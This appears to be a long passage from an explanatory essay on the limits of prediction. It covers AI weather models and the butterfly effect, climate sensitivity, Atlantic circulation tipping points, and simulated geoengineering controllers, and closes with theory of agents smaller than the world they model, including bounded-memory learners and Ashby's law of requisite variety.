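Since about 2022, neural networks have matched and then overtaken physics-based models on many measures of forecast accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. A typical network takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next, for as many days as the user wants. It learns from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

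Neural networks can learn to forecast the weather from forty years of data because they learn a general rule for how one state turns into the next, and they can apply to one region what they learned from similar events in another. Forecasting by finding a past day that looked almost the same as today and seeing what followed would require a far longer record. A 1994 estimate put the wait for a close enough match at about 10³⁰ years.

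But the networks lack the butterfly effect. Palmer reports a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the differences between starting states a thousand times smaller. The differences grew rapidly within hours in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but slowly in Pangu-Weather, a leading neural network. Pangu-Weather is still chaotic, but its errors grow at the same steady rate however small they are, as in Lorenz-63. If the real atmosphere worked like that, forecasters could extend their horizon indefinitely by measuring more accurately.

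### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used such a network, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They started with ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere on a given date and ran GraphCast forward for two days. They compared the result with what actually happened and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They changed every number slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this process up to a hundred times. Then they lengthened the run three days at a time, further adjusting the improved starting state at each length, until the run covered 14 days.

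They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The improved starts reduced the squared error of the ten-day forecasts by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. The average reduction means the typical error fell by about 63 percent. For 61 of the dates, they extended the process to 32 days with more precise arithmetic. They scored the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns by anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted departures from normal match the real ones. By convention, a forecast is useful while its score is above 0.6. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33.

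No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, though, because improving the starting state for 1 January requires data on the weather for the whole of January. Vonich and Hakim show that, for each date they tried, there is a starting state from which GraphCast follows the real large-scale weather for weeks longer than usual. That state differs from the ERA5 estimate by about the typical error in such estimates.

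They conclude from this that small errors may affect the atmosphere's large scales only weakly, and that the networks' lack of a butterfly effect may not be a flaw. If small eddies scrambled the large-scale pattern within two weeks, no starting state should let a model with boxes about 100 kilometres wide match the real weather for a month.

The success may show how easy GraphCast is to steer rather than how predictable the atmosphere is. GraphCast is chaotic, and its errors double about once a day, so a tiny change at the start can redirect its weather weeks later. With about ten million starting numbers to adjust, the search may be able to steer GraphCast onto whatever path the atmosphere took, including turns that began in eddies GraphCast doesn't represent. A related worry is that Vonich and Hakim merely found inputs that exploit flaws in the network. They respond that the same few corrections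 recur across hundreds of dates and make physical sense. On average, the corrections strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 does underestimate part of this flow.

The best check so far is to give the improved starting states to a different model, since states closer to the real atmosphere should help any good model. In Pangu-Weather they cut the error four days ahead by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, and they made some forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the correction, because it doesn't take vertical winds as input and starts from the atmosphere at one time, while GraphCast uses two. Even so, a large part of GraphCast's improvement probably comes from cancelling out its own errors.

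When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent. The rest of the improvement came from corrections specific to each date, which were found with hindsight. It is not yet known whether anyone could find them from the observations available at the time. The study gives a reason to doubt that two weeks is a fundamental limit on forecasting, but it has not lengthened any real forecast.

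### Better forecasts from less detail

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the networks' accuracy and their missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer, larger-scale variables. ERA5 leaves out everything much smaller than about 30 kilometres, and a network that learns in 24-hour steps also misses whatever comes and goes within a day.

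Their first clue came from training a network on the same data in reverse order, so that it learned to work out yesterday's weather from today's. This should be close to impossible. Friction constantly smooths out small differences in the air, and a calculation that runs backward has to recreate them, so even the slightest error grows rapidly. Yet the network was skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had learned something much more reversible than the real atmosphere.

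To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a toy system that they knew in full detail. The two-scale version of Lorenz-96 has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small eddies and change about ten times as quickly. They trained 12 networks of identical design, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. Some networks took only the slow variables as input, and others took all 264. They also varied the time step, from the very short one used to simulate the system to one ten times as long.

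The networks given only the slow variables at long intervals behaved like real AI weather models in that they forecast well, could predict the past and had no butterfly effect. The networks given every variable at the shortest interval behaved like the true system, with small errors growing explosively and predictions of the past diverging. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in the network that was never given the fast variables than in the true system, where the fast variables set the pace of error growth.

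Pangu-Weather allowed a similar test on real weather because its developers had trained four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Small errors in the 1-hour version grew roughly as Lorenz described.

The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days is weaker evidence than the toy system, because a shorter step also means more steps. The 24-hour version loses its skill after about 9 steps and the 1-hour version after about 48, so some of the loss may come from small errors accumulating. The 1-hour version also produces fine detail that ERA5 hardly contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign. In the toy system, networks given only the slow variables kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so there the missing fast variables mattered more than the number of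 steps.

Leaving out small-scale detail can help a forecast. A model that tracks individual eddies needs specific values for them, and some will be slightly wrong. Those errors grow quickly and spread into the large-scale pattern. A model trained without eddies avoids these errors. It learns from thousands of examples how the large-scale pattern usually develops, which already includes the eddies' average effect. Physics-based models benefit less from leaving out eddies, because people have to write the average effect into them as explicit formulas, and those formulas are a leading source of error.

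The trick only stops the model from adding fast-growing errors of its own. It doesn't overcome the butterfly effect, since the real atmosphere still has eddies and 9.3 days is well short of two weeks.

### What the missing detail was for

If a network has no butterfly effect, runs that start from slightly different conditions may spread apart too slowly, and the ensemble will then understate the forecast's uncertainty. To avoid this, newer models generate ensembles directly by adding random noise inside the network.

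*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS are pure neural networks, while NeuralGCM-ENS combines a network with a conventional physics model for the large-scale flow. Each produced 50 forecasts for the five days from 26 June 2021, a time of strong storms over North America.

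At scales of 4,000 kilometres and more, the uncertainty grew realistically in all four models. At around 400 kilometres, the three pure networks started with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble. That spread was already at its maximum, so the test couldn't measure its growth. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of that spread and should have caught up quickly, but it didn't. The pure networks had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but didn't move it from small scales to large ones as the physics-based ensemble did, and in GenCast and AIFS-ENS it piled up at the small scales. Because the test used only one starting date, it can't show how common either fault is.

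A more practical worry is that AI weather models have trouble forecasting "gray swans", events that are physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data, such as a hurricane of unprecedented intensity. They have less trouble with a regional record if they can learn from similar events elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing small scales partly cause the failures, but they haven't shown it.

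They also point to idealised experiments in which learned models with missing variables gave the wrong response when something pushed the system from outside. A daily forecast can still be accurate if the model gets such responses wrong, because tomorrow's weather mostly develops as past weather did. But an agent needs to predict them to know what would happen if it did something new, and its model may fail at this while still scoring well on ordinary forecasts.

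## The climate: predicting averages without predicting days

In January, nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on 14 July, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. The Earth's tilt gives the Northern Hemisphere much more sunlight in July, which shifts the whole range of weather Chicago can expect, regardless of the state of the atmosphere in January. Climate projections similarly estimate how an outside influence on the climate will shift the range of weather, without forecasting individual days.

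### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, defined a climate as the statistics of all the weather over a long but finite period, and distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first kind predicts how the statistics will develop from the present, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. (Later authors use "first kind" for any forecast that starts from an observed state, including daily weather forecasts, as *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* does.) The second kind predicts how the statistics would differ if conditions changed. Lorenz's example was a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air.

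Measurement errors ruin a long weather forecast but usually matter little to a prediction of the second kind, because most starting states lead to the same long-run statistics. The forecaster does need a model that responds correctly to the change in conditions. Forecasters can predict the seasons without such a model by extrapolating from past years, but they can't do this for global warming because no temperature record covers a doubling of carbon dioxide.

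Lorenz also noticed that slow changes in the ocean can help one kind of prediction and hinder the other. They can make the next decade partly predictable from the present, but they also make any single decade unrepresentative, so researchers who want to know how carbon dioxide affects the climate must simulate a much longer period.

### Fifty years of projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations up to 2017. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

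A projection can miss because its climate model is wrong or because people emit more or less than assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the planet's energy balance. By that measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

The test is easier to pass when the record is short, because a wide interval is more likely to include zero. Some of the early successes were also partly luck, because two errors in several 1970s models roughly cancelled. These models ignored the time the ocean takes to warm up, which exaggerated the projected warming, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which reduced it.

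### Why the range for climate sensitivity stays wide

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel under Jule Charney, who had also led the group behind the two-week limit on weather forecasts, used two early climate models to estimate it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Four decades of research have halved the width of that range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now gives a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C, according to *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026).

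Let F be the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre. Let λ be the feedback parameter, the change in the planet's heat balance for each degree of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative, because a warmer planet loses more heat to space. Warming stops when the extra loss matches the extra gain, so

sensitivity = −F/λ

If the planet radiated more heat as it warmed and nothing else changed, λ would be about −3.2 and the sensitivity only 1.25 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and water. Both effects bring λ closer to zero and raise the sensitivity.

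Clouds are the hardest part of the climate to model. Low clouds mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while thin high clouds mostly warm it by trapping heat, so their effect on warming depends on which clouds change and by how much. Climate models, like weather models, have to represent most clouds with approximate formulas. The last full generation of climate models gave sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and clouds account for much of the spread.

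Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, used two decades of satellite data to estimate how clouds respond to temperature, humidity and wind. They found that clouds almost certainly amplify warming. Their estimate of the cloud feedback was 0.64 ± 0.32, compared with 0.45 ± 0.54 in a major assessment from 2020. Although the new estimate was more certain, using it in that assessment's calculation raised and slightly widened the 90 percent range for climate sensitivity, from 2.26–4.70 °C to 2.46–4.98 °C.

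The division by λ explains this, because it magnifies uncertainty in λ more when λ is closer to zero. If λ is −1.3, give or take 0.3, the sensitivity is between 2.5 and 4.0 °C. If new research then puts λ at −1.0, give or take 0.2, the uncertainty in λ falls by a third, but the sensitivity range widens to between 3.3 and 5.0 °C.

Recent work on past climates points the other way. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the air held about as much carbon dioxide as today and the planet was some 4 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Without correction, these figures imply a sensitivity of 4.8 °C. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) fed reconstructed Pliocene ocean temperatures into five atmospheric models. They concluded that smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and terrain had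 warmed the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean further, which reduced the low clouds there and amplified the warming. Carbon dioxide alone would not produce that pattern. After correcting for this and for a similar effect in the last ice age, they estimate a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C.

The two new ranges overlap between about 2.5 and 4.0 °C, which is the same as the IPCC's existing range. This uncertainty comes mostly from scientists' limited knowledge of cloud dynamics, and very little of it comes from chaos. A more capable modeller with better observations could in principle narrow the range considerably.

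### When the averages jump

Averages usually shift gradually as conditions change, but Lorenz pointed out that some systems have two possible climates under the same conditions, and that chance may settle which one prevails. A short equation behaves this way:

dx/dt = x − x³ − f

x can stand for the strength of an ocean current and f for an outside push against it. With no push, x settles at either 1 or −1, depending on where it starts. In this example, x starts at 1 and the push slowly grows.

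| Push f | Where x settles | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 0.39 | −1.16 | 3.01 |

As the push grows, x declines smoothly until it reaches a tipping point at a push of about 0.385, where the upper resting state disappears and x falls to the lower one. Easing the push back to 0.38 doesn't undo the fall, because the lower state still exists there. The push would have to reverse direction and pass −0.385 before x jumped back up.

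The recovery rate is how fast x returns to its resting state after a small disturbance. This rate approaches zero near the tipping point, an effect climate scientists call critical slowing down. A system that recovers slowly drifts further from its resting state, and each value is more like the one before it. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the resemblance between successive values) might therefore give early warning of a tipping point.

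In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to estimate the date of a collapse from such signals. The circulation keeps northern Europe mild by carrying warm surface water to the far North Atlantic, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. They fitted a simple tipping model to sea-surface temperatures and predicted a collapse around mid-century, with a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109, provided the model is approximately correct.

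Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested that method and two others on 10,000 artificial records from a linear system, which cannot tip. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date for every record. A method that extrapolates autocorrelation gave a date for about three quarters of them, and a version that allows for changes in the random disturbances did so for about half.

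All three methods assume that the push grows in a straight line, and when its growth slowed in tests by Ben-Yami and colleagues, the estimated dates were biased even for systems that do tip. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown in a straight line since 1850, but they find that it would continue to do so only under an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use. Direct measurements of the circulation also go back only about 20 years, so researchers use sea-surface temperatures as a stand-in. Those records are sparse in the nineteenth century and dense today, and better coverage alone can change the variance that the methods treat as a warning.

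### The Atlantic circulation in 2026

In June 2026, a workshop brought together 61 experts on the Atlantic circulation. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report broad agreement that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, and that statistical early warnings are not yet reliable enough to use on it. The participants disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850.

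When modellers extended their climate simulations to 2300, the deep branch of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) shut down in every model they ran with the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. This happened even though many researchers have long suspected that climate models make the circulation too stable. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) describes the sequence. Surface warming makes the water lighter, so less of it mixes downward in winter. The circulation weakens and brings less salt north, which makes the surface water lighter still. The deep mixing collapses within 20 to 30 years, and the deep circulation takes another 50 to 100 years to fade.

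Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether the models now err in the opposite direction, by being too unstable. Measurements from 2005 to 2023 show no significant decline, and some of the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases and to cleaner air. They don't claim that the models are probably too unstable, but they list tests that could settle the question, such as checking whether small ocean eddies, which most climate models can't represent, would keep the deep mixing going.

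It is also uncertain how well the two-state picture fits. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), the simulated collapses might be jumps between two stable states or only a long temporary response. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes Utrecht University research suggesting that there may be no fixed temperature at which the circulation collapses, because the speed of warming matters too. The equation above has a fixed threshold, so it can't represent this.

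### AI climate models in a warmer world

AI models run hundreds of times faster than conventional climate models. They can forecast next week's weather well even without reproducing the butterfly effect, but to project the climate they must respond correctly to conditions missing from their training data. Lorenz had a similar worry about the simple formulas of 1975, which might fit the data well but become "quite poor when extended beyond the range of the data".

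*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models from six groups. The models learned from reanalysis data for 1979 to 2014 (one used slightly different years) and then simulated the atmosphere through 2024, given the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. The organisers withheld carbon dioxide levels because a network can infer the date from their steady rise and memorise when each El Niño happened. Most of the AI models matched the average climate more closely than a conventional model did, although the conventional model was not fitted to the same data. Several of the AI models underestimated the warming trend.

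The harder test made the whole ocean surface 2 or 4 °C warmer. No observations exist for such a world, but in physics-based models land consistently warms more than the sea. The hybrid model NeuralGCM and the purely neural DLESyM came close to that result. Two other models warmed the land, but not more than the sea. Three cooled it, which is implausible next to a much warmer ocean. These errors may arise partly because some networks need a filler value for sea temperature over land, which their makers left unchanged in the test. But ACE2.1-ERA5, one of the three that cooled the land, doesn't use a filler.

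Good agreement with the past can also be misleading. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) reports that most of the eight models correctly show the stratosphere cooling over time, although their inputs include none of the causes, such as rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. The networks have probably learned to associate a cooler stratosphere with a warmer ocean. Another model reproduces a regular cycle of stratospheric winds, but only for the years it trained on. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls historical performance a "necessary but insufficient" test.

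If an agent cooled the surface with reflective particles while carbon dioxide kept rising, ocean temperature and carbon dioxide would no longer rise together as they did in the training data. A network that relied on the old pattern would predict the result incorrectly.

### Holding the temperature at a target

Researchers have tried steering the climate in simulations. Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues published the first such simulation with several simultaneous temperature targets in 2017. Simone Tilmes and colleagues published a set of 20 runs in 2018, called the Geoengineering Large Ensemble, or GLENS. Greenhouse gases in these runs rise steeply throughout the century. From 2020, the simulated operators inject sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere at 15 and 30 degrees north and south. The gas forms droplets that reflect sunlight, as it does after a large volcanic eruption.

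The goal was to keep three numbers at their 2020 levels: the average global temperature, the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. Once a year, a feedback controller compared the simulated temperatures with the targets and adjusted the four injection rates.

The controller kept all three numbers near their targets until the end of the century, while the same model without injections warmed by several degrees. By then, the controller in the 2017 simulation was injecting 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly three times what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991.

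The controller can succeed with a fairly poor model of the climate. Suppose a planner believes that each million tonnes a year cools the planet by 0.1 °C, when the true figure is 0.07. A fixed plan to cancel 4 °C of warming would cancel only 2.8 °C, leaving an error of 1.2 °C. A controller would instead measure the error each year and add the tonnage it calculates will cancel it. Each correction would remove 70 percent of the error. If greenhouse gases add 0.05 °C a year, the error settles at 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07 °C. This example ignores natural variation and the slow response of the ocean, which force a real controller to react more gently. Kravitz and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by designing a strategy in one climate model and applying it in another that stood in for the real world. Regular correction came much closer to the target than a schedule fixed in advance.

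Anything the controller was not holding in place could still change. Global rainfall decreased. Because the targets were annual averages, the injections cooled summers too much and winters too little. The droplets also heated the stratosphere. John Fasullo and colleagues found in 2018 that in the GLENS runs the Atlantic overturning circulation sped up and the polar oceans kept warming. More measurements would not have prevented these changes, because four adjustable injection rates can hold at most four independent quantities at chosen values.

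The simulations also assume that one authority sets the targets and continues the injections for 80 years, with suitable aircraft and accurate temperature records. If the injections stopped abruptly late in the century, much of the warming they had offset would return within a decade or two. The real climate must also respond to the droplets roughly as the model does, or at least in the same direction, because a correction in the wrong direction would make the error larger.

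Correcting errors after they appear is good enough for a drift of a few hundredths of a degree a year, but it may be too late for a tipping point. In the two-state equation, the current stays collapsed even if a controller detects the drop in x and returns the push to 0.38.

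## An agent smaller than the world it models

The simulated climate controller tracked three temperatures and ignored almost everything else about the planet. Any agent that is part of the world it models has to ignore most of that world, because its memory is only one part of that world. This limit doesn't depend on chaos, and better instruments don't remove it. It is less clear how much the limit matters, since an agent may do well without most of the detail.

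### Inside the environment

Demski and Garrabrant explain the limit with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her mind is smaller than that world, so it can't hold an accurate, detailed model of everything in it.

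Suppose Emmy's memory has m bits and the rest of the world has k bits. Her memory can be in 2^m states, while the world, including Emmy, can be in 2^(m+k). If k is only 10, each state of her memory has to stand for 1,024 states of the world on average, so she can't tell them all apart, however she encodes what she knows.

A computer program can contain and use its own full source code, by a trick called quining. So self-reference alone doesn't stop Emmy from having a complete model of the world, even though that model would contain a model of Emmy, which would contain another model of the world, and so on. The count rules out an agent that could represent every state its world might be in. It still allows a perfect model of a very orderly world, just as one sentence can fully describe a wall of a billion identical bricks.

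This undermines the standard theory of learning. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of complete hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis, so the true one isn't on her list, and several mathematical guarantees for Bayesian learners no longer apply to her. AIXI, an ideal agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, avoids the problem because, like Alexei, it is larger than the world it models. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI.

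If Emmy could predict herself perfectly, she would have a different problem, which more memory wouldn't fix. To choose between two actions, she has to work out what would follow from each. If she knows that she won't take one of them, its probability is zero, and the probability of any result given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because, in logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the program doesn't take the $10.

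### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton coined the term "big world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent smaller than its world may have no room for the best fixed solution to its problem. If so, it should keep revising an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances. Researchers call this tracking.

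Suppose a forecaster can store only one number and has to predict the temperature in a city where the seasons swing 14 °C either side of the yearly average. The best fixed number is that average, and its typical error is about 10 °C. If the forecaster instead stores the average of the past month and keeps updating it, the typical error from the seasons falls to about 2.5 °C, because the single stored number only has to fit the current time of year.

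Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis" that deep neural networks will keep converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Both can be true, since networks could converge on a model that still leaves out most of the world.

Researchers who study big worlds usually limit the agent by hand, for example by capping its memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent being part of its world. One of the worlds they consider is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. One can build a working computer from these cells, and so in principle an agent. The agent is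 a finite patch of the grid that takes in signals, updates its interior and sends signals out.

An agent smaller than the world it models is provably in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. Its capacity can't exceed the size of its interior, so it can never produce some patterns of behaviour. A larger agent can do more, but every finite agent has this limit. The proof doesn't show that the missing behaviour would be useful for anything.

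A further theorem seems to support Javed and Sutton directly, because it implies that an agent does worse if it ever stops learning. But it applies to agents with one particular goal, which Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. An agent scores well if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. No program can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues compare the errors of two predictors, one frozen and one that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero. The need to keep learning therefore follows almost directly from how the goal is defined, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent running a warehouse would have the same need. Lewandowski and colleagues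 call the link between interactivity and adaptability speculative.

In another test, agents observed only their own actions. Simple linear networks maintained their scores and improved as they grew, especially when they had more layers. Standard nonlinear networks' scores collapsed, so extra capacity helps only an agent that can use it.

### A learner with M memory states

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) shows how much worse a simple learner does when it is short of memory. The truth is one of N possibilities and never changes. In each period the learner guesses which one it is and then receives a noisy signal, but never finds out whether the guess was right. An ideal Bayesian would eventually identify the truth with certainty.

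Leung's learner has a memory with only M states, and its current state is all the information it has. Before the first period, it fixes a guess for each state and a rule for moving between states as signals arrive, aiming to be right as often as possible in the long run.

Suppose a learner must decide which of two possibilities is true, and each signal it receives is right two times out of three. With two memory states, the learner can do no better than to guess whatever the last signal supported, and it is wrong a third of the time. With three, it can put an undecided state between two confident ones and rarely leave the confident ones, which reduces its error rate to slightly more than a fifth. Eleven memory states can bring the error rate below one in a thousand, according to a formula that Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved in 1970.

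With three possibilities, the learner also has to decide which of them to learn about. Let I be the number of times likelier the correct signal is than each incorrect one, and suppose the learner has three memory states. It can give one to each possibility and follow the latest signal, which makes it right with probability

I / (I + 2)

Or it can ignore one possibility and use all three memory states to tell the other two apart. It is then always wrong when the ignored possibility is true, which happens a third of the time, but it does better in the other cases. Overall, its chance of being right approaches

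(2/3) × I² / (1 + I²)

| I | Right when considering all three | Right when ignoring one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 64% |

If I is below 3, the learner does better to ignore a possibility that is just as likely as the others. Leung calls this optimal ignorance, and it becomes more attractive as the number of possibilities grows. When N = M, N is even and all possibilities are alike, ignoring half of them beats the best strategy that treats them all equally whenever I is below

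¼ (√(9N² − 32N + 32) + N)

This is about 2.7 for four possibilities and 99 for a hundred.

The learner should ignore possibilities that are improbable, bring little reward for a correct guess, or are hard to distinguish from another possibility. Leung points out that the resulting behaviour resembles familiar human biases. For example, someone who is fairly sure of their own ability may use all their memory to judge a teammate, and go on blaming the teammate however often the team fails. Two learners who start with the same beliefs and goals and see the same signals can also disagree forever if one has more memory.

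### The threshold between small and big worlds

If M is much larger than N, Leung's learner can do almost as well as the ideal Bayesian. One good design arranges the memory like a star, with a branch for each possibility. A signal that supports the current branch moves the learner one step outward. A signal that supports a different possibility only sometimes moves it one step back. The learner can change branches only by returning to the centre, so a long branch protects it against a run of misleading signals. For any fixed problem there are constants K and r, with r below 1, such that the best achievable loss is less than

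K × r^⌊(M − 1)/N⌋

The exponent is the length of a branch, rounded down to a whole number. The loss therefore shrinks exponentially as the memory per possibility grows.

The star needs far less memory than a learner that stores raw signals. If there are ten possible signals, a learner that stores them raw can keep only the last six in a million memory states. The star records only how strongly the evidence favours one possibility, so the memory it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible signals.

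Leung then lets the world and the memory grow together, with N proportional to M^h for some fixed h. The threshold is h = 1.

- If h < 1, memory grows faster than the number of possibilities, and the loss goes to zero. This happens, for example, if M = N².
- If h ≥ 1, memory per possibility stays bounded. Whatever rule the learner uses, the number of possibilities that it guesses more than a negligible share of the time becomes vanishingly small compared with M. If the loss settles to a limit, that limit is 1 − p, where p is the most prior probability that such a small set of possibilities can hold.

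If one possibility has a prior probability of one half and the rest share the other half equally, p is one half and the learner ends up wrong half the time. If no small set of possibilities holds an appreciable share of the probability, p is zero and the learner is almost always wrong.

The result assumes that a correct guess scores 1 and any other guess scores 0. It also assumes that any sizeable fraction of the possibilities holds a sizeable share of the prior probability, and that no signal favours one possibility over another by more than a fixed factor. Finally, the possibilities that hold nearly all the probability must stay distinguishable by a fixed margin as N grows.

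By this definition, a world is big even if the learner always has 1,000 memory states per possibility. As N grows, the evidence for the true possibility has to outweigh more rivals, and each signal adds only limited evidence, so the branches would have to keep getting longer. But the theorem describes a limit that may be very far away. If each step along a branch doubles the odds, a branch of 1,000 steps can outweigh roughly 10³⁰¹ rivals, so a learner with 1,000 states per possibility would do well in any world with fewer possibilities than that.

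It also matters what N counts. M is the number of memory states, not bits, so a 30-bit memory has about a billion states, enough to give a million to each of a thousand possible diagnoses. But if N counts every possible setting of 300 on/off switches, a 290-bit memory has too few states by a factor of 1,024. Leung assumes that each possibility has its own best action, so a planner who would release the same grain reserve in response to any of ten thousand different harvest failures can treat them as one possibility.

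### What a regulator needs

Leung's learner only has to guess, while an agent that steers something also needs enough different actions. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out this requirement in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Imagine a dial with nine positions, numbered 0 to 8. A disturbance turns it to any one of them, and a regulator may then turn it forward by 0, 3 or 6 places. The regulator can always bring the dial to 0, 1 or 2, but it can't confine the dial to fewer than three positions. Two disturbances can end at the same position only if the regulator responds to them differently, so with three responses at most three disturbances can end at any one position. In general,

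number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The data-rate theorem gives a similar minimum for the information that a controller must receive.

Ashby's law applies in this form only if a given response never leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. A thermostat needs only two responses, on and off, because heating corrects the cold from an open window as well as from a cloudy day. The regulator also doesn't need to eliminate differences that nobody cares about. If any dial position from 0 to 2 is acceptable, three responses are enough.

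In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a more ambitious claim, the good regulator theorem, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They judged a regulator by the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the outcomes differ, it could lower the entropy by always giving one of the two. The simplest of the best regulators therefore give one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

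The theorem proves much less than its title suggests, because the "model" it requires doesn't have to predict anything. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. A heating system that keeps a bedroom at exactly 45 °C has perfectly predictable outcomes, but the room is too hot. In 2021 the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a fix, in which the regulator has to store its observations before it learns which goal to pursue. If there are enough possible goals, its memory must keep everything the observations reveal about the system's state. A regulator that knows its goal in advance can store much less.

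### What competence reveals

Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, and an agent's choices between them can reveal the world's dynamics. Suppose an event follows a certain action 35 percent of the time, and the agent must try that action 20 times. If the agent first moves left, it succeeds only if the event happens at most k times, and if it first moves right, it succeeds only if the event happens more than k times. An ideal agent should go right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 upward, so an observer who sees only these first moves can work out that the probability is about a third.

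More attempts make the estimate more precise, so the error bound from the first section shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. But the bound is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that manages 51 steps at 90 percent of the best possible rate could be wrong by up to 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. Such an agent may be very competent in ordinary times without having learned how likely a crisis is.

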